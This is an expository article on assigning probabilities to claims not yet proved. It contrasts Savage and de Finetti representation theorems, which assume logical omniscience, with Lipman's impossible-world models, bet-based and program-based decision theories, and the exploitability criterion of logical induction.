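# Beliefs about unproved claims: representation theorems versus exploitability criteria

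## Probabilities for claims a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted

A person is logically uncertain about a claim when what they know settles whether it is true, but they have not done the computation needed to find out. Someone who knows what a square root is, but has never worked out the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2, is logically uncertain about that digit. So is a mathematician who knows the axioms of arithmetic and wonders whether they imply some conjecture. Probability theory is the usual way to handle uncertainty, but its standard justifications require certainty about everything that one's knowledge implies. Two lines of research try to avoid this requirement. Economists infer an agent's probabilities from its choices. Researchers in logical induction, a theory from 2016, treat an agent's probabilities as prices and ask whether a fast computer program could profit from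 them without limit.

One example illustrates both approaches. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) describes an agent choosing between 100 dollars and a closed box. A blackboard states that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise holds 200 dollars. Lipman stipulates that the box holds the 200 dollars. A laptop could find the digit almost instantly, but the agent doesn't have one and must choose now.

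Most people would say that there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, so the chance of an empty box is one in ten. The box is then worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 dollars on average, which is more than 100. This reasoning is sensible, but the classical theory of rational choice does not allow it.

### Facts and computations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons one might be unsure what a computer will print despite knowing its program. The input may depend on a coin toss that one did not see, and one has to look to find out how it fell. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which one could work out by thinking but has not had time to. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of observations, covers the first kind of uncertainty but gives no guidance on the second.

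Suppose there is a second box besides Lipman's, and someone rolled a ten-sided die to decide what to put in it. They left it empty on a 1 and put in 200 dollars on any other number. The agent knows no more about one box than about the other, and 180 dollars looks like the right value for both.

Mathematical conjectures show the same thing on a larger scale. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that then had much evidence behind it but no proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on November 20, 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps a day later. Nobody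 had observed anything new about the physical world. The hypothesis already followed from the axioms in 2016, yet a mathematician who gave it a probability of 95 per cent then was not foolish. P versus NP, the question whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, remains open, and a reasoner cannot even be sure that the usual axioms settle it.

### States, acts and expected utility

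In decision theory, a state is a full description of one way things might be. An act is an option, modelled as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Taking the 100 dollars gives 100 dollars in every state, while taking the box filled according to the die roll gives nothing in states where the die showed 1 and 200 dollars in the rest. A preference is the agent's ranking of one act against another. A utility is a number for how much the agent values a consequence, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities.

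The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

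The agent's attitude to money also affects whether it should take the box. If its utility is proportional to dollars, it should refuse the box only if it thinks the box is more than 50 per cent likely to be empty. If its utility is proportional to the square root of the money, as it might be for a cautious agent, that threshold drops to about 29 per cent. An observer who sees the agent take the 100 dollars therefore needs a way to separate the effect of its probabilities from the effect of its attitude to money.

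### Savage's theorem: probabilities from choices

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, found one in 1954. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had taken the value of money for granted and derived probabilities from bets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had taken probabilities for granted and derived utilities. Savage derived both at once, from preferences between acts. His result is a representation theorem, a proof that one can describe choices satisfying certain axioms as maximising some quantity, in this case expected utility. In plain words his seven axioms are these:

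1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking never runs in a circle.
2. Where two acts give the same consequence, that consequence plays no part in the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. A consequence that the agent prefers to another stays the better one whatever event it learns of, leaving aside events it treats as negligible.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
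5. There is at least one consequence that the agent prefers to another.
6. The agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act on any single piece never overturns a strict preference.
7. A technical condition extends the ranking to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

The second axiom is the most important. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain it with a race between horses A, B and C. One bet pays 100 dollars if A wins, another pays 100 dollars if B wins, and the agent prefers the bet on B. If both bets are changed to also pay 100 dollars if C wins, the agent must still prefer the one that includes B, because the change affects both bets equally.

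If an agent satisfies all seven conditions, there is exactly one probability function over events, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the act has higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything, or even know that it has probabilities. An observer can infer them from its choices. An agent that would rather hold a ticket on horse A than one on horse B assigns A the higher probability, and comparisons with tickets on long sequences of coin tosses determine the exact number.

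Pawitan and Lee add that the race may already be over. Savage's theory applies unchanged to a finished race, as long as the bettor has not heard the result, so one might treat the digit the same way.

### De Finetti's theorem: probabilities from prices

De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, derived degrees of belief more directly, from prices. An agent names a price for a sentence, at which it will buy or sell a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. The other party then decides who buys and who sells. Pawitan and Lee compare this to letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. If an agent believes a claim to degree 0.25 but names 10 cents, the other party can buy a share for 10 cents that the agent values at 25 cents. When stakes are small enough that each dollar is worth the same to the agent, it is safe for the agent to name its actual degree of belief as the price.

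A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose the agent prices "the digit is 1" at 10 cents and "the digit is not 1" at 80 cents, where a share pays $1 if its claim is true. A bookie who buys one share of each pays 90 cents and collects $1 whether or not the digit is 1, so the agent loses 10 cents.

| | Agent's result on "the digit is 1", sold at $0.10 | Agent's result on "the digit is not 1", sold at $0.80 | Total |
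|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is 1 | −$0.90 | +$0.80 | −$0.10 |
| The digit is not 1 | +$0.10 | −$0.20 | −$0.10 |

The agent takes in 90 cents and pays out a dollar. If its two prices had added up to more than a dollar, the bookie would have sold it both shares instead. The bookie only has to know that exactly one of the two sentences is true, and doesn't need to know anything about square roots.

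The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices for bets are coherent, meaning that they follow the probability axioms, exactly when there is no Dutch book, a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss. The axioms require that each price lie between 0 and 1, that logical truths have a price of 1, and that the prices of two incompatible claims add up to the price of "one or the other". Prices that break any of these rules allow a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices obeying all the rules do not.

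### Where both theorems assume logical omniscience

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Both theorems implicitly require this, though neither lists it as a condition.

In Savage's framework, logical omniscience comes from the usual reading of a state as a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. If the agent knows the rules of arithmetic, they hold in every state, and so do their consequences, including the value of the 10,000th digit in Lipman's example. The box in that example is empty if the digit is 1 and otherwise holds 200 dollars. The digit is not 1, so the box holds 200 dollars in every state. As a function from states to consequences, it is the same act as "receive 200 dollars". An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms and likes money must take the box and value it at 200 dollars, not at 180, which would be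 the expected payoff if the digit had a 10% chance of being 1. If the digit were 1, the same reasoning would put the value at zero.

The comparison with a finished horse race fails because one can describe without contradiction a world in which another horse won, but not one in which the square root of 2 has a different 10,000th digit. For the box that someone filled by rolling a die, there is a consistent state for every number on the die, and Savage's theory gives the sensible value of 180 dollars. The theory therefore values the two boxes differently, even though the agent is equally ignorant about both.

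De Finetti's theorem leads to the same conclusion when applied to the price of logical truths. Suppose the agent corrects its earlier mistake and prices the two sentences at 10 and 90 cents, which add up to a dollar. A bookie who has computed the digit can still buy 200 shares of "the digit is not 1" for 180 dollars and collect 200. The agent loses 20 dollars in every possible outcome, because the digit can have only one value. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point using implication. A coherent reasoner never gives a claim a higher probability than something it implies. Since 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every true claim about a digit of pi, the reasoner must be at least as sure of each such claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

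Demanding a price of 1 only for tautologies, the truths that one can check with a truth table, does not avoid the difficulty. This weaker demand does not cover a sentence about the square root of 2, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the converse theorem then fails, because an agent can satisfy the axioms and still face a certain loss. Tautologies are also not always obvious. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a first-year student who meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, and starts to draw up its truth table. The student is unsure at first and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Nobody would call this irrational, yet a Dutch book exists against the student at every moment before the end.

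The demand also perversely favors guessing. An agent that knows a sentence is either provable or refutable, but not which, is certain to be open to a sure loss at any price strictly between 0 and 1, but may avoid one at 0 or 1. If avoiding sure losses were all that mattered, the agent with the box should guess, even though a guess reflects its evidence much worse than 90 cents does. Defenders of the classical theory reply that it describes an ideal reasoner, and Pettigrew agrees that logical omniscience is a fair demand on agents without limits of computation or memory. This reply does not resolve the difficulty for other agents. The first bookie found a confusion in the agent's beliefs, whereas the bookie who wins the 20 dollars has done a calculation that the agent has not.

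The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem in 1950. Savage wrote in 1967 that his theory required a person to compute a remote digit of pi before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question the same year.

### Two repairs

The first repair is to weaken what the axioms require. The agent's states may then include impossible worlds, which contain a hidden logical contradiction but which the agent treats as possible. If the states include a world in which the digit is 1, the box can again be worth 180 dollars. Lipman proves a representation theorem that derives such worlds from the agent's choices. Hacking's idea, which Pettigrew develops, makes a similar change to Dutch book arguments by counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world that the agent has not yet ruled out. Selling at 90 cents is then not a mistake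 until the agent has worked out the digit.

The second repair keeps arithmetic as it is and weakens the opponent who looks for Dutch books. In logical induction, the only bookies allowed are those whose strategies a program can produce in polynomial time, and a reasoner's prices count as exploitable only if such a bookie can gain from them without limit while risking a limited sum. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs on an input of length n never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough boundary between practical and impractical computations, since for n = 100 a program that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

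## Deriving beliefs from choices when the agent misses logical consequences

An observer could try to model an agent that misses logical consequences by keeping Savage's axioms and adding impossible worlds to his states. Lipman gives three reasons against this:

- It multiplies the acts. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2, there must be at least 100,000 states by Lipman's count, and every act must name a payoff in each. Savage's first axiom would then require the agent to rank all these acts, a strange demand on someone who finds calculation hard.
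- Nothing determines which contradictions to include. If the blackboard had put 200 × 1 dollars in the box and the agent somehow missed that this is 200 dollars, the model would need a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200.
- Savage's axioms concern what the agent would prefer after learning any event. Nobody has sensible preferences after learning that envelope a holds 10 dollars more than b, b holds 10 dollars more than c, and c holds 10 dollars more than a.

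Savage suspected in 1967 that any attempt to drop logical omniscience from his theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. Lipman keeps the consistent states and ordinary acts unchanged and derives the impossible worlds from the agent's choices, much as Savage derived probabilities and utilities.

### Information sets and the choices that follow them

Suppose an urn holds two balls, marked 91 and 97, and someone draws one. Since 91 = 7 × 13, only 97 is prime. The agent knows what is in the urn and what a prime number is, but it has not tried to factor 91.

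Lipman's model begins with a set of pieces of information, which can be sentences in any language. This example needs only three, "the ball shows 91", "the ball shows 97" and "the ball's number is prime", abbreviated 91, 97 and prime. The modeller decides which sets of them are consistent. Given arithmetic and the contents of the urn, {91, 97} and {91, prime} are inconsistent. The consistent sets are {91}, {97}, {prime}, {97, prime} and the empty set, which stands for having heard nothing. Lipman calls these information sets because each is something the agent could truthfully learn.

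A truly possible state is a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if anything is added. The two such states here are {91} and {97, prime}. Information sets are logically equivalent if they hold in the same truly possible states, so {97} and {prime} are logically equivalent because each holds only in {97, prime}.

An act assigns a payoff to each truly possible state, as in Savage's theory. The agent can choose between a sure payment of 80 dollars and a bet that pays 100 dollars if the ball shows 97 and nothing if it shows 91.

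Savage started from a single ranking of acts, but Lipman starts from a separate ranking for each information set, which describes how the agent chooses once it has received that information and finished thinking about it. The modeller must know all these rankings, but the agent need not know in advance how it would respond. For example, the agent might prefer the bet after hearing "97" but prefer the 80 dollars after hearing "prime", because for all it knows 91 is prime too.

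No probabilities on the two truly possible states can reproduce both choices. Each piece of information leaves only the state {97, prime}, so an expected-utility maximiser would respond to both in the same way. Lipman attributes the difficulty to identifying a piece of information with the set of states in which it is true, rather than to Bayes' theorem or the averaging over states, both of which he keeps.

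### Worlds that match the agent's reasoning

Lipman calls two information sets recognised equivalent if they are logically equivalent and the agent ranks acts the same way after each. The agent with the urn treats {97} and {97, prime} alike, so it recognises their equivalence, but it does not recognise the equivalence of {97} and {prime}.

The next step is to add worlds until two pieces of information hold in the same worlds exactly when the agent recognises them as equivalent. A world is any set of pieces of information, even an inconsistent one, and the pieces in the set are those true in that world. All the truly possible states must stay in the collection. For the urn, it is enough to add the impossible world {91, prime}, in which the ball shows 91 and 91 is prime, because "prime" then holds in two worlds and "97" in only one.

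Lipman then defines when one information set is more informative than another for this agent. Set I is more informative than set J if the agent recognises I as equivalent to I and J together, so that learning J after I would change nothing, or if the agent recognises I and J as equivalent. For the agent with the urn, {97} is more informative than {prime}, but not vice versa. By his Theorem 1, a collection of worlds matches the recognised equivalences exactly when, for all I and J, I is more informative than J if and only if J holds in every world where I holds.

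Such a collection does not exist for every agent. Lipman calls the agent's rankings consistent if they meet two conditions:

1. The ordering is transitive. If I is more informative than J, and J is more informative than K, then I is more informative than K.
2. I is more informative than J exactly when I is more informative than each single piece of information in J.

Theorem 2 is that a matching collection of worlds exists if and only if the agent's rankings are consistent. Both conditions are necessary because inclusion between sets of worlds is transitive and because J holds in a world exactly when each of its pieces does. To prove that they are also sufficient, Lipman constructs a world for each information set by pooling the information in all the sets that the agent recognises as equivalent to it.

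### Adding probabilities

Theorem 3 builds an expected-utility model from the worlds, with a probability for each world, a utility function and a payoff for every act in every impossible world. After each information set, the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility over the worlds in which that information holds. The theorem excludes null information sets, after which the agent is indifferent between all acts.

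Such a model exists only if the rankings are consistent and each can be described by assigning numbers to acts. Lipman proves that these two conditions are enough if either of two others also holds. The first is that the pieces of information include at least one contradiction. The modeller can then duplicate each truly possible state, add the contradiction to the copy, and choose payoffs in the copy that account for whatever the agent does once it knows the state. The second is that an agent that knows the state ranks acts only by the utility of their payoffs in that state, with a utility function that is the same in every state and takes all real values. In that case, the modeller needs no copies.

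Lipman also requires that the truly possible states compatible with any non-null information have positive probability. Otherwise a modeller could give them all probability zero, and the theorem would be almost trivial.

For the urn, the following model with utility equal to dollars reproduces the agent's choices:

| World | True in it | Probability | Bet on 97 | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
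| The ball shows 97 | 97, prime | 1/2 | $100 | $80 |
| The ball shows 91 | 91 | 1/4 | $0 | $80 |
| Impossible world | 91, prime | 1/4 | $0 | $80 |

After "97" only the top row remains, so the bet is worth 100 dollars and the agent takes it. After "prime" the top and bottom rows remain. The probability that the ball shows 97 is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, so the bet is worth about 67 dollars and the agent takes the sure 80 dollars instead. If the agent thinks the two balls equally likely, this refusal shows only that it gives the impossible world a probability above 1/8. An observer could find the exact probability by varying the sure payment until the agent switches, at about 67 dollars.

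This calculation assumes that the bet pays nothing in the impossible world because the ball there shows 91, but Lipman's Theorem 3 does not restrict what acts pay in impossible worlds. The construction in his proof gives a different model of the same agent, with four equally likely worlds: the two truly possible states, a world in which only "prime" is true, and a world in which none of the three sentences is true. In each of the last two worlds, an act pays the sum of what it pays for 91 and what it pays for 97. After "prime", the bet is worth (100 + 100)/2 = 100 and the sure payment (80 + 160)/2 = 120, so the agent again takes the sure payment. The two models also agree on every other choice.

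The two models give the agent different beliefs. After "prime", the probability that the ball shows 97 is 2/3 in the first model and 1/2 in the second. Lipman's general proof spreads probability evenly over the worlds, apart from any null states, and fits the agent's choices by adjusting the payoffs in impossible worlds. The choices therefore do not determine the agent's probabilities for logical claims unless the modeller adds a rule for what acts pay in impossible worlds. Lipman suggests searching for such rules as a next step.

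### Which worlds to add

The set of worlds is not unique either. In the urn example, adding another world in which the ball shows both numbers and is prime would leave the recognised equivalences unchanged.

Assumptions about the agent's reasoning narrow the choice of worlds. Suppose the agent always recognises when a single statement implies another. Lipman proves that, if no piece of information is itself a contradiction, the modeller can build every world from the truly possible states in two steps. The modeller first takes the statements true in all of several states, and then pools several of the resulting sets. One such world contains p, q and everything that follows from either alone, but not "p and q". It suits an agent that draws the consequences of each premise but never combines premises. The agent with the urn reasons less well, because it misses the step from "prime" to "97".

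At the other extreme, Lipman considers an agent that recognises every logical equivalence. He finds that if the agent's rankings meet the modest conditions of Theorem 3 and its language is rich enough, it has an expected-utility model with added worlds, even if it violates Savage's sure-thing principle. These added worlds have nothing to do with logical mistakes, so an observer who needs added worlds to fit an agent's choices cannot conclude that the agent has missed a logical consequence.

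### Agents that the theorem excludes

Lipman accepts that transitivity rules out some plausible limited reasoners, in particular those with a fixed amount of time to compute. Suppose an agent that hears I has just enough time to work out J, and one that hears J has enough time to work out K. One would expect I to be more informative than J, and J more informative than K, but I not to be more informative than K.

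Whether an agent breaks the condition depends on what it does when told both I and J. If it uses the time saved to reach K, its choices change, so by Lipman's definition I was not more informative than J. The condition excludes agents for whom the hint makes no difference, for example because reading I takes up all their time.

The condition on single pieces also excludes another common type of person, who learns nothing from hearing p or q alone, because both were already obvious, but sees a new conclusion on hearing them together. Lipman calls this case quite plausible and does not defend the condition as strongly as transitivity.

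The theory is also hard to test. Lipman concedes that an observer may never see enough of an agent's conditional preferences to test it conclusively. Even the urn example requires five rankings, and an agent that has heard "97" cannot unlearn it.

### The "as if" reading

A common objection to theories of limited reasoning is that they give the agent a harder problem than the one it could not solve. An agent that cannot compute a digit must choose the best response to that inability, which also takes computation. Deciding how much to compute takes further computation, and so on without end.

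Lipman replies that his agent does not perform the calculation. The worlds, probabilities and expected utilities describe whatever the agent manages to do, so it makes no sense to ask how the agent computes them. Economists usually read Savage's theorem in the same way, taking the agent to choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

The reply meets the objection, but it means that an observer can use the theorem to describe an agent, while the agent cannot use it to decide what to do. An agent deciding whether to take a box of uncertain contents cannot look up the probability of the impossible world, because an observer would derive that probability from the choice the agent has yet to make.

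Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) raise a different problem in *Language-based Decisions*. They accept that a model need not match how the agent thinks, but observers are supposed to learn the agent's preferences from concrete choices between acts. The theory describes those acts as functions on states, which may not be the states the agent has in mind. Other theorems avoid this problem by starting from descriptions in words.

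### Bets on sentences

In *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026), an agent chooses among bets on lists of sentences. A bet pays a fixed prize if at least one sentence on its list is true, and nothing otherwise. The observer sees only which bets the agent prefers, and never has to give the agent any information.

Their central definition is of subjective implication. An agent perceives that one sentence implies another if adding the first to a list that already contains the second never makes the bet more attractive. For someone who knows that 91 is not prime, adding "prime" to a list that contains "97" does not make the bet more attractive. With the probabilities in the table above, the agent with the urn values a 100-dollar bet on "97" at 50 dollars and a 100-dollar bet on "97" or "prime" at 75. The agent would pay the extra 25 dollars for the possibility that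 the ball shows 91 and 91 is prime.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume only that each bet is at least as good as itself and that preferences between bets are transitive. From this they derive a set of states and, for each list, the set of states in which the agent takes the list to be true. Every state for one list is also a state for another exactly when the agent perceives that the first list implies the second. There is a largest such set of states and, if the agent distinguishes only finitely many lists, a smallest one. Both are unique except for relabelling and duplicates, and every set of states between them also fits.

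The theorem does not assume that the agent follows any rules of logic. The modeller can add separate axioms requiring the agent to treat equivalent sentences alike, to follow implications from one sentence to another, and to understand "and", "or" and "not", and can use bets to test each one. The axioms for "or" and "not" characterise the agent's states only if its preferences are rich enough. This means, roughly, that whenever the agent denies that one list implies another, some list must describe an exception.

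An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983 shows how these tests work. Subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, and ranked three statements by likelihood. Eighty-five per cent ranked "feminist" above "bank teller and feminist", and that above "bank teller". The second ranking is a logical error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But subjects may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not feminist", or "and" as "or". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose offering a bet on "bank teller and feminist" and then adding "bank teller" to the statements on which it pays. If subjects read "and" as "or", the addition is worthless to them, but under the other reading it has value.

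Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also apply their framework to a 2014 voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. The correct answer was red or blue with equal chances, and each subject saw a signal that was right two times in three, then voted alongside two computers. If the answer was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with probability 2/3. Subjects earned 20 dollars if the majority was right. A subject's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which happened only when the answer was blue, so subjects should always have voted blue. After 40 rounds, 80 per cent were still not voting strategically. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model these subjects as missing one implication, from "my vote decides the outcome" to "the answer is blue".

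In an earlier version of the paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also gave axioms under which the agent assigns probabilities to its subjective states. A bet is then worth its prize multiplied by the probability that at least one sentence on the list is true, as the agent understands those sentences. They call this interpretation-dependent expected utility. Comparisons between bets determine the ratios of these probabilities. If the agent with the urn is indifferent between a prize of 3 on "97" and a prize of 2 on "97" or "prime", it thinks the longer list is one and a half times as likely to contain a true sentence.

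Bets on single sentences provably cannot separate an agent's likelihoods from its understanding of logic. If an agent prices "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", it may have ordinary probabilities and misunderstand "and", or it may understand logic perfectly and have likelihoods that do not add up as probabilities should. Bets on lists of sentences can distinguish these cases, because an agent with perfect logic never gains from adding "bank teller and feminist" to a list that contains "bank teller", whatever its likelihoods.

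Acts with several payoffs cause a further difficulty, because an agent with faulty logic may not know what such an act pays. Suppose that one act pays 4 units of utility if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she is not. Another pays 3 if either "bank teller" or "bank teller and feminist" is true of her, and 1 if she is not a bank teller. The first act pays more in every logically possible case. But an agent that reads "bank teller" as "bank teller but not feminist" has a world in which "bank teller and feminist" is true and "bank teller" is false. In that world, the second act pays both 3 and 1 according to its description, while the first pays 2. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume that the agent definitely prefers one act to another only if the first act's expected utility on its least favourable reading is higher than the second's on its most favourable reading. If the agent gives that world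 a probability above 1/2, it has no definite preference for the first act and may choose the second.

The framework also distinguishes two ways of learning. When the agent with the urn works out that 91 = 7 × 13, it can drop the impossible world, which is ordinary conditioning on an event. A subject who realises that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller may instead keep all four worlds and change only which sentences are true in them, so that "bank teller" becomes true in the world where "bank teller and feminist" already was. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that a change in preferences can be described in this more general way exactly when the agent still perceives every implication it perceived before. Ordinary conditioning also satisfies a further requirement on which sentences the agent thinks can be true together.

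### Programs as objects of choice

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) describes an agent who chooses between short programs of the form "if t then a else b". The test t is a statement that is true or false, and a and b are each either an action, such as buying a share, or another program of the same form. The theorem derives the states and outcomes instead of taking them as given.

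Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. Some subjects read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients survive treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of those who read about survival and 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. Blume and colleagues treat the two descriptions as different tests, and define an agent's theory as the set of tests it takes to be true. If the theory includes "90 of 100 live if and only if 10 of 100 die", and the same for the other figures, the agent must choose alike in both cases. Otherwise it may choose differently and still maximise expected utility.

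Their main axiom is cancellation. Take two lists of programs of the same length and pair them off. Suppose that, however the tests come out, the two lists as wholes lead to the same actions the same number of times. If the agent finds the program from the first list at least as good as its partner in every pair but the last, then in the last pair it must find the program from the second list at least as good. One case is:

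| | Program from the first list | Program from the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | if t then a else c | if t then b else c |
| Pair 2 | if t then b else d | if t then a else d |

If t is true, each list yields a once and b once, and if t is false, c once and d once. An agent that prefers the first-list program in pair 1 must therefore find "if t then a else d" at least as good as "if t then b else d". The shared outcome when t is false does not affect the preference, which is Savage's sure-thing principle. Longer lists give conditions that do not follow from the sure-thing principle and transitivity combined.

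Blume and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the general form of this axiom if and only if they have an expected-utility representation in which the theory is true. If the agent leaves some programs unranked, the representation may need several pairs of probabilities and utilities, and the agent prefers one program to another when its expected utility is higher under every pair. If the agent can compare all programs, one pair is enough, and a state only has to specify which tests are true.

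A single ranking of programs also determines the conditional rankings that Lipman has to assume. The agent prefers a to b given t if it prefers "if t then a else c" to "if t then b else c". These preferences are easier to observe because the agent chooses before it learns whether t is true. But they show only how the agent plans to respond. An agent that is told that 91 is prime might factor 91 and choose differently.

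In the basic theorem the agent must respect all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It need not know any arithmetic that its theory leaves out, so "the 10,000th digit is 1" can be a test whose truth it doesn't know. But it must treat "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" the same as "it is not the case that either t₁ and t₃ are both false or t₂ and t₃ are both false", although the equivalence takes some work to see. In general, deciding whether a test is consistent with a theory is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

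Blume and colleagues therefore prove a version without this requirement. They fix a finite set of tests and count every assignment of true and false to these tests as a state, even one that makes a test and its negation both true. The representation theorems still hold. The modeller can then restore parts of logic separately, for instance by requiring that "t₁ and t₂" always has the same truth value as "t₂ and t₁".

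However, an observer can learn little about the agent's beliefs from their theorem. In one example there are two actions and one test, and the agent ranks a first, then "if t then a else b", then "if t then b else a", then b. Any probability for t above 1/2 fits these choices, so the observer learns only that the agent thinks t more likely than not. This is because the set of programs is finite, whereas Savage's agent ranks infinitely many acts. The theorem also constructs the outcomes, so Blume and colleagues say one should interpret the result in terms of beliefs and desires only if there is an independent reason for choosing those outcomes. When the outcomes are fixed in advance, such as sums of money, they need randomised programs and further axioms, including one that the agent ranks the outcomes in the same order whatever the test results.

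Bjorndahl and Halpern also describe actions with sentences. Each action is an instruction to make some sentence true, such as "the minimum wage is 15 dollars". The sentence leaves much open, such as whether businesses will close. They assume that the agent can compare all actions, and they add axioms under which it chooses as if each instruction led to the closest state in which the sentence is true. The agent's preferences determine which state counts as closest.

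### Agents that speak different languages

*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) starts from two agents' languages and does not model choices. It defines a language as a set of sentences together with the ones its speaker believes. In its example, one agent describes the oil price in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, at 15 dollars per 100 yuan. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first agent cannot express exactly. The widest range the first agent can express within it is 80 to 100 dollars, and the narrowest that contains it is 70 to 110 dollars.

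Guerdjikova and colleagues call these the inner and outer translations. Their main condition is that, for any sentence x of one agent and y of the other, y implies the inner translation of x exactly when the outer translation of y implies x. This ensures that neither translation is vaguer than it has to be. They prove that translations satisfying their conditions exist if and only if one can treat both languages as partial descriptions of a single set of states.

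Each agent must draw every propositional consequence of its beliefs. It may fail to believe that 91 is not prime, but it cannot overlook a tautology. The model therefore demands more of agents than Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's does. It derives a shared set of states without using probabilities. If the agents already have probabilities, a translated sentence gets a range of probabilities. For example, an agent that gives "between 80 and 100 dollars" a probability of 0.3 and "between 70 and 110" a probability of 0.5 can conclude only that the probability of "between 500 and 700 yuan" is between 0.3 and 0.5.

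## Setting prices that no fast trading program can exploit

The theorems of the previous section describe the beliefs behind an agent's choices but give no method for arriving at good beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the beliefs, which they express as prices. They set a standard that the prices must meet and give an algorithm whose prices meet it.

### The criterion

The reasoner learns mathematics from a deductive process, a procedure that publishes a finite set of proved sentences each day and never withdraws any. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, the process publishes on day n every sentence with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers.

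Each day the reasoner writes down a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and, as in de Finetti's theorem, must buy and sell shares at that price. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner believes now from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when the sum has fifteen ones.

A trader is a program that receives the day number n and writes an order for that day. It must finish within a number of steps polynomial in n, so it gets more time each day. For each sentence, the order contains a formula for the number of shares to buy or sell. The formulas can use all prices up to and including day n. For example, a trader can compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in amounts equal to the price difference.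 If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5 cents. It gains 1 cent whether or not the sentence is true, without using any information about what the sentence means.

The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. This is required because prices and orders depend on each other. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave the reasoner no safe price. It would gain by buying at 49 cents, where the sentence is true, and by selling at 50 cents, where it is false. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

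Many shares have not paid out yet, so the theory needs a way to value them. Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and if every sentence the deductive process has published so far is true in it. It need not otherwise obey the rules of arithmetic, so the same digit of pi can be both 7 and 8 in a plausible world until the published sentences rule this out. Lipman derived his impossible worlds from an agent's choices, whereas here the deductive process determines which worlds remain plausible.

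A trader's net worth in a world is its cash, plus $1 for every share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. Before then the trader can lose at most $4.50, the price of nine shares. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day.

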